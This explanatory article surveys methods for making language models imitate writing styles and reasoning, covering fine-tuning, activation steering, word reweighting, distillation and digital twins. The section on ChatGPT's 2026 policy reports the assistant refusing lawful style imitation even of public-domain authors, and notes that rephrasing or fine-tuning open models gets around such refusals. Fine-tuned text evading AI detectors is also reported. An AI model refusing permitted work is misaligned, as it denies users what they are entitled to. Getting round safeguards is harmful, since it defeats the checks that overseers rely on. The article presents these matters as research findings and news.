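After fine-tuning, the odds ratio for the experts' judgments of style was 8.16. The paper describes this as an eightfold preference, but the experts chose the AI text slightly less than three times as often as the human text. The odds of choosing the AI text are the square root of the ratio, 2.86, which means the experts chose it 74 percent of the time (2.86/3.86). Treating 8.16 as ordinary odds would give 89 percent.

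| Judges and question | Prompted models: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The experts' reasons help explain the reversal. They rejected Gemini's prompted imitation of Junot Díaz because it was sentimental and full of metaphors, whereas Díaz's narrator is blunt and gossipy. The fine-tuned version had Díaz's Spanish slang, parenthetical asides and sentence fragments, and all three experts preferred it to the human imitation.

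Fine-tuning also removed most of the features that AI detectors pick up. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted texts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30), and none of the human imitations. GPTZero flagged 91 percent of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés were part of the difference, since texts with a larger share of their words in stock phrases tended to get higher Pangram scores. But clichés accounted for only about 16 percent of the link between a high Pangram score and rejection by the experts, so the experts were mostly responding to something else.

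The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. The prompted results average three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from one model and 30 authors. Among the experts, prompted GPT-4o scored 32 percent for style, slightly above the prompted average. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrases in the fine-tuned texts, and the researchers generated a new text in the rare cases where one copied the original or left out required content. Although readers made thousands of judgments, there was only one fine-tuned text per author.

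Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's style for 29 of the 30 authors. The exception was Tony Tulathimutte, whose two books made up the smallest training set, but across all 30 authors the amount of text had no detectable effect on the outcome.

### Why novelists can succeed where bloggers fail

For prompting alone, these results largely agree with the failures on blogs and Reddit. Experts usually rejected the prompted imitations of famous authors, and detectors caught nearly all of them. The success came from fine-tuning, which *Catch Me If You Can?* deliberately left out because most people have too little text and a separate model for each user would be expensive.

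That fairly describes the Enron employees, who each had about 26 emails, or roughly 8,000 words, in the training half of the collection. Two novels contain well over 100,000 words. But the bloggers had about 80,000 words each, as much as many books. Fine-tuning might work for the bloggers, but neither experiment included it.

Novelists and their editors revise a book before it is published, so it may be more consistent than a blog written over several years. Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent authors were easier to imitate. A model's general training data is also likely to include famous authors' books, along with reviews and discussions of them.

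The standard of success may matter just as much. A verifier tests whether a text could pass as the author's own. The readers had an easier question, namely which of two imitations was closer to the original, and a model can win that contest while both imitations are still some way off. The AI detectors don't settle this, because a text can seem human without seeming to be by Díaz. Running an authorship verifier on the fine-tuned texts would be a useful next step. (Whether an imitation would deceive people who know the author personally is a separate question.)

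The results also depend on who judges the texts. When comparing the same prompted texts with human versions, experts clearly preferred the style of the human versions, while general readers were evenly split. The general readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. A novelist's publisher might care most about general readers, since they resemble the people who buy books, while the novelist might care more about the experts.

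All the models in both experiments are now old, although the newer ones that Gupta and Ishihara tested also mostly failed.

### ChatGPT's refusal to imitate named authors

In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing the easiest option, a direct request to write in an author's style. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes how the refusals expanded within two weeks. On 15 July, the research outlet No Latency reported that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but would still imitate dead ones. By 27 July, when the news site Ars Technica ran its own tests, ChatGPT also refused to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. Moon (2026), in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, also reported refusals for both living and dead authors.

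ChatGPT offers broad traits instead of a particular author's style. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* that it proposed an original piece built on "small-town dread" in place of a scene in Stephen King's style. Hajdari reports in *Copyright win* that for John Steinbeck it offered stark naturalism, economic hardship, rural landscapes and social inequality, and then wrote a 750-word story on those lines. Most of these traits describe what Steinbeck wrote about rather than how he wrote his sentences.

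OpenAI has not explained the change and did not answer Ars Technica's questions about it. Its published rules for model behaviour from the previous December contain no such restriction on text. The Next Web infers that the rule now covers every author still in copyright, because ChatGPT gave that reason when it refused to imitate Agatha Christie, who died in 1976. But Dickens's novels have long been out of copyright, so either the rule is broader than that or ChatGPT applies it inconsistently.

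In No Latency's audit of 35 responses from five chatbots, Perplexity also refused to imitate living authors. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added caveats about originality, while Google's Gemini complied without caveats. The sample is small, and the results show only whether the chatbots would comply in July, not how well they imitated the authors.

The evidence on quality is only anecdotal. One Reddit user complained that very specific prompts used to produce exactly the right text. Hajdari thought AI homages often read flatter than the originals, with short paragraphs and little flow. Neither impression comes from a blind comparison.

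The refusals probably do little to prevent serious imitation. Hajdari notes that describing the style without naming the author may still work, and Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that users can get around such rules by rephrasing their requests. More importantly, the best results came from fine-tuning, and anyone with the books and some technical skill can fine-tune an open model that no chatbot company controls.

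### Style, copyright and the market for books

Copyright in the United States protects an author's expression, including the actual words, but not a style. Anyone may write a spare story about an old fisherman. Reprinting pages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* can infringe, however, and so can a reworded version that is "substantially similar" to the original. ChatGPT offers a general mood but refuses to imitate an exact style, which keeps it well within what copyright allows.

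Most stylistic imitations would therefore be lawful if a person wrote them. The main dispute is over training, for which AI companies copied millions of books, often without permission. They argue that this was fair use, an exception to copyright that courts assess by weighing four factors. The fourth is the effect on the market for the copied work.

Authors argue that a model can damage the market for their books even if its output copies nothing. The US Copyright Office gives the example of thousands of AI-written romance novels, which would take sales from the human-written novels used in training and make those novels harder to find. The Office calls this harm market dilution and concedes that the theory is "uncharted territory".

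Two federal judges in northern California took opposite views of the theory in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted it in principle but ruled for Meta because the authors had not backed it with enough evidence. He indicated that future plaintiffs would have to show that a model can produce competing books, that those books sell in the same market, that they reduce sales, and that the harm would be smaller if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works.

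The critics' main objection, as in Alsup's comparison, is that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that a thousand people who read Barbara Cartland and then write romance novels infringe nothing. They answer that AI developers copy the books, which human readers don't do, and that this copying needs a legal excuse. The legal difference is real, but it doesn't show that copying any particular book causes the harm to the market. That is much easier to show for a model fine-tuned on one author's complete works than for a general model trained on millions of books. The researchers similarly argue that fine-tuning a model on one author to imitate that author should not count as fair use, and that general models have a stronger case.

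Their experiment supports part of the market argument by showing that a cheap model can produce short passages that readers prefer to those of trained imitators. This held even for imitations of famous authors, whom Chhabria had expected to be less vulnerable. But the readers did not buy anything, read a whole book, or know which texts came from a machine. Disclosure might reduce the preference, as correct labels did in Haverals and Martin's experiment, while a much lower price could make readers more willing to choose machine-written text.

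In the Anthropic case, Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company then settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement therefore addressed the piracy but did not resolve whether imitating an author is legal. Neither judge's decision binds other courts. In July 2026, OpenAI was still fighting lawsuits from authors and publishers, and one complaint cites ChatGPT's "uncanny ability" to produce text similar to copyrighted work.

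## Changing style while the model generates

Prompting and fine-tuning happen before the model writes its first word. Two other kinds of methods act at every word and leave the model's weights unchanged. One edits the model's activations, and the other changes the probabilities of the candidate words. Both usually need more access than chatbot users have, so researchers mostly test them on small open models.

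### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2), and each layer produces a new list of numbers, h. To get a steering vector for formality, a developer runs formal and informal texts through the model, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

v = (average h for formal texts) − (average h for informal texts)

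While the model writes, the developer's code replaces h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α makes the text less formal.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two formal texts have activations of (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two informal ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 2), so v = (3, 1). If the model is about to write something informal, with h = (1, 1), then α = 0.5 moves h to (2.5, 1.5) and α = 1 moves it to (4, 2), near the formal texts. α = 4 moves it to (13, 5), far from all four texts.

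The two groups of texts should differ only in style. If the formal texts were all contracts and the informal ones all football chat, v would partly represent the difference in topic. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) avoided this by having a model answer the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one to show a trait and one to avoid it. They made vectors for 36 traits in each of two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

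The effect of a given α depends on the length of v and on how many layers the developer edits. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) therefore scales v so that α = 1 covers the average gap between the two groups, as in the example above.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

Middle layers often work best. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, tried to change the sentiment of GPT-2's output at each of its 12 layers. Layers 6 to 8, counting from 0, gave the best balance of control and text quality. Edits to the first three layers made the model repeat words such as "stupid", and edits to the last three had little effect. (Their method is a refinement of the simple vector. A second network splits the activations into many separate features, and they amplify the features that are active more often in positive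 texts than in negative ones.)

They also varied the strength, using openings that GPT-2 never continued positively without steering.

| Strength α | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 29.3 |
| 0.1 | 35.5% | 27.3 |
| 0.6 | 98.4% | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 85.8 |
| 2.1 | 99.2% | 125.8 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and equals e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. Raising α from 0.6 to 2.1 improved control by less than one percentage point but nearly quadrupled perplexity.

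Perplexity is only a rough guide to fluency, because good but unusual text also has high perplexity. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026), texts from Falcon, a prompted model, had a perplexity above 1,900 but ranked in the upper half on a measure that corrects for rare words.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a version of Llama 3 toward six emotions and had 190 people rate the results. Between no steering and the highest strength, 0.35, the average rating out of 7 rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.91 to 3.10 for anger, but did not rise for surprise. For most emotions, the text became harder to understand beyond a strength of about 0.15. This threshold is low partly because the researchers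 edited every layer at once. Readers also noticed side effects that an automatic classifier mostly missed, such as sadness in texts steered toward fear.

Subbiah and colleagues choose the layer and strength with a simple search. They try strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers and have a language model score the answers to five questions. They keep the combination whose answers express the trait most strongly while averaging at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, then refine the strength in steps of 0.1.

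### Keeping activations in their normal range

The layers after the edit have learned to process only the activations that ordinary text produces. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a large α makes text incoherent because it gives these layers input unlike anything in their training. The right strength may also differ between texts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same vector had a weaker or even opposite effect on some inputs.

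Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, therefore calculate a separate α for each token. They choose the largest value that satisfies

d(h + αv) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance from the average of texts that already show the target behaviour, and ε is the distance that 95 percent of those texts fall within. The distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the texts vary little. In the two-dimensional example, with ordinary distance and ε = 2, α can be at most 1.66 for an activation of (1, 1) and at most 0.63 for one already at the formal average, (4, 3).

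Averaged over seven datasets, this method steered all six models tested better than a fixed α of 1 or 1.5. However, the tests covered behaviours such as refusing requests, and none measured style.

Adding v also changes the length of the activation. In the example, moving from (1, 1) to (4, 2) more than triples it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the original length after each edit and limits how far the activation can move along v, and reports that the combination consistently helps fluency. But Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that restoring the length after a fixed edit made little difference in seven models, and could do harm when steering was strong. When they fixed the direction and let the length grow by 20 percent, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on sentiment, toxicity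 and truthfulness barely changed. The benefit in *A Coin Flip Per Token* may therefore come mainly from the limit on movement.

Other methods change how the activations are moved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) follows the curved region that natural activations occupy instead of a straight line, and its outputs were more like unsteered ones. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes the part of the steering vector v to which the model's behaviour is most sensitive.

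### Which styles respond to steering

In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, the vectors for formal and informal tone were among the ten most effective in both models, along with those for bullet points and words in capitals. The vectors for rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the ten least effective. The researchers suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines.

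Those rankings come from tests on short questions like the ones that produced the vectors, which are the best case. Many traits became weaker when the models had to summarise documents or write emails. Combining traits was even harder. Adding two vectors at once lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method, and most methods had no visible effect with four vectors.

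With steering, politeness was harder to add than to remove. At a steering strength of 0.3, Chen and colleagues raised the share of impolite continuations of polite openings from 5 to 52 percent, but raised the share of polite continuations of impolite openings only from 5 to 27 percent. With full fine-tuning, the shares were 8 percent and 19 percent, respectively. Perplexity was 35 with steering and 16 with fine-tuning. Steering could also reverse a text's stance, so developers who use it to change style should check for changes in stance.

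An individual author's style combines many traits, so a single vector captures it poorly. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) made separate vectors for aspects such as tone, structure and figurative language. The vectors had much in common but partly conflicted, and a plain average cancelled some useful differences. The researchers therefore gave more weight to components that were large or agreed with the other vectors. For each text, they looked for the largest α that did not make the model repeat itself or fail to finish.

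They tested the method by rewriting Reddit posts, tweets and longer texts in the style of particular authors. It matched the authors' styles better than other steering methods or prompts that described the style. Showing the model a sample also scored well, but mostly because the model copied the sample's wording, as Gemini did in Gupta and Ishihara's test. Human judges preferred the steered Reddit posts to those of TinyStyler, a model trained for this task, but did not compare them with a prompted model's output.

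*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering directly with prompting, and the results mostly favoured prompting. Steering did as well or better on personality traits but much worse at imitating public figures. Steered texts averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. They scored 44 for keeping to the topic, against 79 and 82 for two kinds of prompt.

Steering might still be useful for removing a habit from a model's default style. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses language models' overuse of epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which writers correct themselves for emphasis ("a good plan, no, a great one"). The paper proposes comparing emphatic and plain paraphrases of the same sentences to get a vector, and subtracting it. This is only a proposal so far, and the vector might also carry traits the developer wants to keep.

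### Reweighting candidate words

The second family leaves the activations alone and changes the probabilities just before the model picks a word:

p′ ∝ p_base × (p_style / p_anti)^α

Here p_base comes from the model that is writing, p_style from a model trained on the target style, and p_anti from a model that writes in the opposite style or an ordinary one. The symbol ∝ means we divide the results by their total so they add up to 1.

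Suppose the model has to fill the gap in "We need to ___ more staff" in a formal style. Assume for simplicity that the base and anti-style models give the same probabilities.

| Word | Base and anti-style | Style | Result, α = 0.5 | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| get | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| hire | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| recruit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

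For α = 0.5, the three products are 0.6 × √(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.346, 0.3 × √1 = 0.3 and 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.224. Dividing each by their total, 0.870, gives the probabilities in the table. At α = 1, the base and anti-style probabilities cancel, leaving only the style model's. At α = 2, the resulting probabilities are more extreme than the style model's.

Strong reweighting can also damage fluency. Suppose the base and anti-style models both give an odd word a probability of one in a million, and the style model gives it one in a thousand. At α = 2 the formula multiplies the word's base probability by a million, so it becomes a strong candidate even though all three models give it a low probability.

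*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by boosting only words that the base model already ranks among the most likely. The method also needs no second model. It scores each word by how much more often it occurs in, say, polite texts than in other texts, then multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring candidates by a fixed factor. For reading level, a factor of about 4.5 worked best.

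They compared this with prompting and two older methods. DExperts uses the formula above, with one model trained on the target style and another on its opposite. GeDi uses a smaller model to estimate which next words fit the target. They used GPT-4o to check whether each text matched its target style, which was one of three reading levels or one of three degrees of politeness. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

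| Method | Reading level: correct | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: correct | Politeness: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 37% | 12.0 | 57% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39% | 11.9 | 22% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35% | 13.1 | 69% | 15.6 |
| Word counts | 85% | 8.9 | 77% | 25.9 |

The gain in politeness made the text less fluent by this measure, but the gain in reading level did not. The comparison is unfair to prompting, though, because it used a base model, and an instruction-tuned model would probably do much better with the same prompt.

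### Earlier methods and a new test of them

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models, 2019) uses a classifier to score the text as the model writes, and adjusts the model's activations to raise that score. DExperts followed in 2021. Later systems, such as those in *Merge and Guide* (2025), combine specialised models to pursue several goals at once.

According to Diallo and colleagues, the first steering vectors, in 2022, needed a separate optimisation for every sentence. A year later, researchers instead subtracted the activations for opposite prompts, such as "love" and "hate". In 2024, a team that included several of Diallo's co-authors made style vectors by averaging the activations of labelled texts. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes style vectors made by optimisation and by averaging, which takes much less computation.

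Lorandi and Belz retested older systems under equal conditions and found that most did worse than their developers had reported. A fine-tuned model produced the requested positive or negative sentiment in 93 percent of cases, GeDi in 91 percent, PPLM in 74 percent and DExperts in 50 percent. Llama 2, a model from 2023, reached 91 percent with a simple prompt, nearly matching the best specialised system.

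DExperts' score of 50 percent is what we would expect with no control at all. Chen and colleagues list DExperts as producing 94 percent positive continuations from neutral openings, so it may not have worked properly in the new test. The choice of classifier also affected the scores, as GeDi scored 98 percent with one and 81 percent with another.

### Prompting and steering as changes to one belief

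The first section described a model's output as a weighted average over possible authors. Sample texts in a prompt change those weights because they are evidence about who is writing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering changes the same weights, but by shifting the model's starting assumption. For one persona or style, their formula is

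log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNˢ

where p is the model's belief in that persona, b its starting point, α the steering strength and N the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a and γ set the size of the two effects. The exponent s is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach a belief of 50 percent, because √16 = 4 offsets b. With α = 1, it needs only four. If the prompt has four examples, raising α from 0 to 1 to 2 raises the belief from 12 to 50 to 88 percent. A small change in the prompt or the vector can therefore have a large effect when the belief is near 50 percent.

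The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1, with five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the probabilities of the model's answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

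This evidence strongly supports a narrow claim, that the formula describes average yes-or-no answers at moderate steering strengths. The formula breaks down when α is too large, and steering had no clear effect in at least one other model. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for the style of longer texts, although formality or politeness might well behave the same way.

Prompting and steering also differ inside the model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. So a prompt and a steering vector might change the model's belief equally, while only the vector pushes the activations out of their normal range. This could be one reason prompting tends to damage coherence less than steering does.

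### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Best use | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Access to any chatbot | Most everyday tasks, including several traits at once | The default style remains, and the strength is hard to adjust precisely |
| Fine-tuning | Many sample texts and the ability to train a model | Long-term use of one style, especially a particular author's | Copying from the training texts, and a new round of training for each style |
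| Activation edits | Access to the model's internals and contrasting texts | One broad trait, such as formality, at an adjustable strength | Incoherence, side effects and weak results on new tasks |
| Reweighting | Control over word probabilities, plus labelled texts or a second model | Traits that depend on word choice, such as reading level | Odd words, and probably little control over structure |

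A prompt is usually the best place to start, because it takes little effort and current models follow instructions well. Activation edits suit developers who run an open model and want an adjustable control, for example to offer the same answers at several levels of formality. They should tune the strength on the kinds of text the model will write, since a vector that works on short questions may have little effect on an email. Developers can also combine the two methods. If Bigelow and colleagues' formula holds for style, adding a weak vector would reduce the number of writing samples the prompt needs, with less risk to coherence than using a strong vector alone.

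## Getting a model to reason like a particular person or model

Prompts, fine-tuning and steering can all change how a text reads, but some people also want a model to imitate reasoning. For example, they may want a cheap model to solve problems the way an expensive one does, or a model to answer a survey in place of a customer who has no time to fill it in. "Reasoning like" a person or another model can mean three different things.

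A model could imitate Maria, a hypothetical accountant who approves expense claims, by writing notes in her style, approving the same claims, or checking the same things in the same order. Approving the same claims doesn't show that the model follows the same steps. If Maria rejects claims without receipts, and most of those happen to be large, a model that rejects large claims without checking for receipts will usually agree with her.

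| Sense | Test | What a match doesn't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sounding like the reasoner | Count the phrases typical of the original's written reasoning | That the answers are right, or the same |
| Reaching the same conclusions | Give both the same new questions and compare the answers one by one, including mistakes | That both got there in the same way |
| Taking the same steps | Check whether both spend the most effort on the same problems | That the steps are the same, since different steps can take equally long |

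The test of steps is the weakest of the three. An assessor could strengthen it by giving Maria and the model pairs of claims that differ only in the receipt, and checking whether their decisions change together.

### Distillation

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often in thousands of words, before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Distillation can give a smaller model a similar ability with less compute. A strong model, the teacher, solves a set of problems, and the developer fine-tunes the smaller model, the student, on the teacher's written reasoning and answers. The training loss is the same cross-entropy loss as in pre-training, averaged over the teacher's tokens, so a filler word like "hmm" gets the same weight as a token in the step that solves the problem. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a whole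 attempt for ending in the right answer.

In 2023, imitating a stronger model looked like a poor way to gain ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT, and human raters thought their answers were about as good. But more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples barely covered.

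Since then, developers have begun to train students on long worked solutions, and the students start out stronger. The gains now show up in tests with right and wrong answers. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a student with 7 billion weights that scored 55.5 percent on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, where GPT-4 scored 9.3 percent. Its teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model from China. So the 2023 verdict no longer holds for mathematics, at least when it comes to reaching the right answers. It is less clear whether students also follow their teacher's steps.

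### Where students spend their effort

Researchers usually measure a model's effort by the number of tokens it writes while reasoning. In a 2025 study described by MIT News, de Varda and colleagues found that the problems that require the most processing by reasoning models also take people the longest. For each task, they computed the correlation between the logarithm of the token count and the logarithm of the average human response time. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 over seven tasks, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relation and 0 would be no linear relation.

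Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, applied this measure to distillation. (The title's first phrase comes from a story about someone who tries and fails to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, then forgets how to walk normally.) They tested DeepSeek-R1, six of its students with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and the instruction-tuned models paired with those students, which stood in for the students before distillation. The six tasks ranged from arithmetic to everyday judgments about causes.

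| Models | Correct answers | Correlation of effort with human time | Correlation of effort with the teacher's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 97% | 0.64 | – |
| Students | 90% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Before distillation | 86% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The students gave more correct answers than the undistilled models, but their effort tracked human difficulty less well. The last column is the more direct test of imitation, because the students trained on the teacher's text, not on human behaviour. Their effort matched the teacher's no better than before distillation, and the slight decline in the match could be due to chance.

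The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall. Suppose the teacher writes 100, 200 and 600 tokens on three problems, and the student writes 300, 350 and 250. Both write 900 tokens, but the student writes the fewest on the problem that needed the most.

Hu, Peng and colleagues attribute the change to a fixed multiplier: students needed about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer, however hard the problem. That can't explain the lower correlation. If a student multiplied every token count C by 2.44, then

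log(2.44 × C) = log 2.44 + log C

and adding a constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. The student would have kept the earlier 0.53. The multiplier describes averages, so the lengths must also have changed unevenly from one problem to the next. Another complication is that the researchers counted only the reasoning for students but the whole response for the models without distillation. All six students also had the same teacher, so other teachers might give different results.

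Critics doubt that token counts reveal much about reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises two objections. Vankov and colleagues object that models write long passages even for "2 + 2", and Dujmović argues that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Hu and Wang, who also worked on the distillation study, respond to the first objection with easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as adding two numbers or three. Two open models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This makes wordiness alone an unlikely explanation, but it does not answer Dujmović's objection.

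Results on new tasks are mixed. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people chose which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a short story. After controlling for text length, the effort of all eight models tested correlated with the time people took, at 0.20 to 0.55. The lowest correlation came from DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher. People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People were right 48 percent of the time on stories R1 got wrong, compared with 83 percent on the others. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), however, reports no general link between effort and human time in tasks with made-up words. A student whose effort differs from its teacher's is probably not following the same steps, but matching effort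 is much weaker evidence that it is.

### Habits and phrases

A 2025 experiment gives a more favourable picture of students. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek-R1 solve each one once. They kept every solution, including the roughly 15 percent with wrong answers, and fine-tuned a base model with 32 billion weights on them. Its score on the 2024 contest rose from 17 to 61 percent. The best of three models that others had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, using 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 51 percent. (The comparison favours distillation a little, since the 920 solutions carry the skill of a much larger model.)

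The student also wrote like its teacher, often using "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which were rare in the base model's solutions. To test whether it had learned more than these words, the researchers blocked them during generation. Its score on the 2024 contest fell to 50 percent, still far above the base model's. By GPT-4o's count, the student now tried a new approach 4.4 times per problem instead of 7.9. It sometimes expressed doubt in Chinese instead, which the block did not cover.

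The words therefore seem to help the student change course, but the habit doesn't depend on them entirely. They matter less on easier problems. The ban lowered the student's score by only 2 points on MATH500, a set of less difficult questions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) likewise reports that discouraging such words in a student with 1.5 billion weights barely affected its accuracy on MATH500 and shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens each.

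This evidence is compatible with the January 2026 study, because a student can learn to go back over its steps, and get more answers right by doing so, while often doing it on the wrong problems. Hu, Lu and colleagues' student wrote about 14,000 tokens on the contest and 4,200 on MATH500, so it did respond to large differences in difficulty. The January study looked at smaller differences within a task. *ReJump* (2025), which analyses reasoning as a tree of steps and jumps between them, also found that students explore and check more after distillation than before. But they also overthink and forget more, and some did worse on MATH500.

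Small student models can learn the form of long reasoning without benefiting from it. In an example from Yin and colleagues, one such model working on a probability puzzle reaches a correct intermediate result, outputs "wait", and then repeats the same clause until it reaches its output limit without answering. In one stage of training, using shorter examples reduced such failures from 28 to 16 percent on one set of mathematics problems, but they rose from 52 to 60 percent on the AIME, possibly because hard problems need longer reasoning.

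A student model may also reason worse in a style other than its own. According to *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, small models learned less from solutions polished by a stronger model than from solutions they had written themselves, even though the polished solutions got higher quality scores. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning trained the student to reason in its own style, and fine-tuning on another model's text makes it reason in ways that reinforcement learning didn't train.

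This is no reason for a developer who mainly wants correct answers to avoid distillation, but it does suggest testing the student before and after distillation on easy problems as well as hard ones. Hu, Peng and colleagues, like Hu, Lu and colleagues, propose reinforcement learning after distillation so that the student learns which of its new habits lead to right answers.

### Digital twins of people

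When one model learns to imitate another, the developer can generate as much of the original model's reasoning as they are willing to pay for. Most people leave little written reasoning behind. Someone building a digital twin, a model meant to answer or write as a specific person would, therefore usually gives it that person's survey answers or messages. Researchers mostly test whether the twin reaches the same conclusions as the person.

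Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the broadest such test, with 19 studies that had preregistered outcomes. Their 1,784 participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The researchers created a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers in a prompt of about 128,000 characters. They then asked the people and their twins the same new questions, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

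They measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also computed the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each of 164 outcomes.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
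| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The accuracy of 0.75 is only slightly above the 0.73 achieved with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative, and at 0.20 it is low. Changing the settings or the model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised it to 0.23 at best. Models have improved since, but nobody has shown that better models alone solve the problem.

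### How a twin can match the group and miss the person

Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real answers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Same guess for all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | undefined |
| First set of twins | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second set of twins | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |

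The first set of twins gets the group's average exactly right but doesn't distinguish Ana, who dislikes the idea, from Dev, who loves it. The second set overstates everyone's enthusiasm, so its average is too high, but it ranks all four people correctly. A company that wants to know whether the group likes a product would prefer the first set, but one deciding whom to call needs the second.

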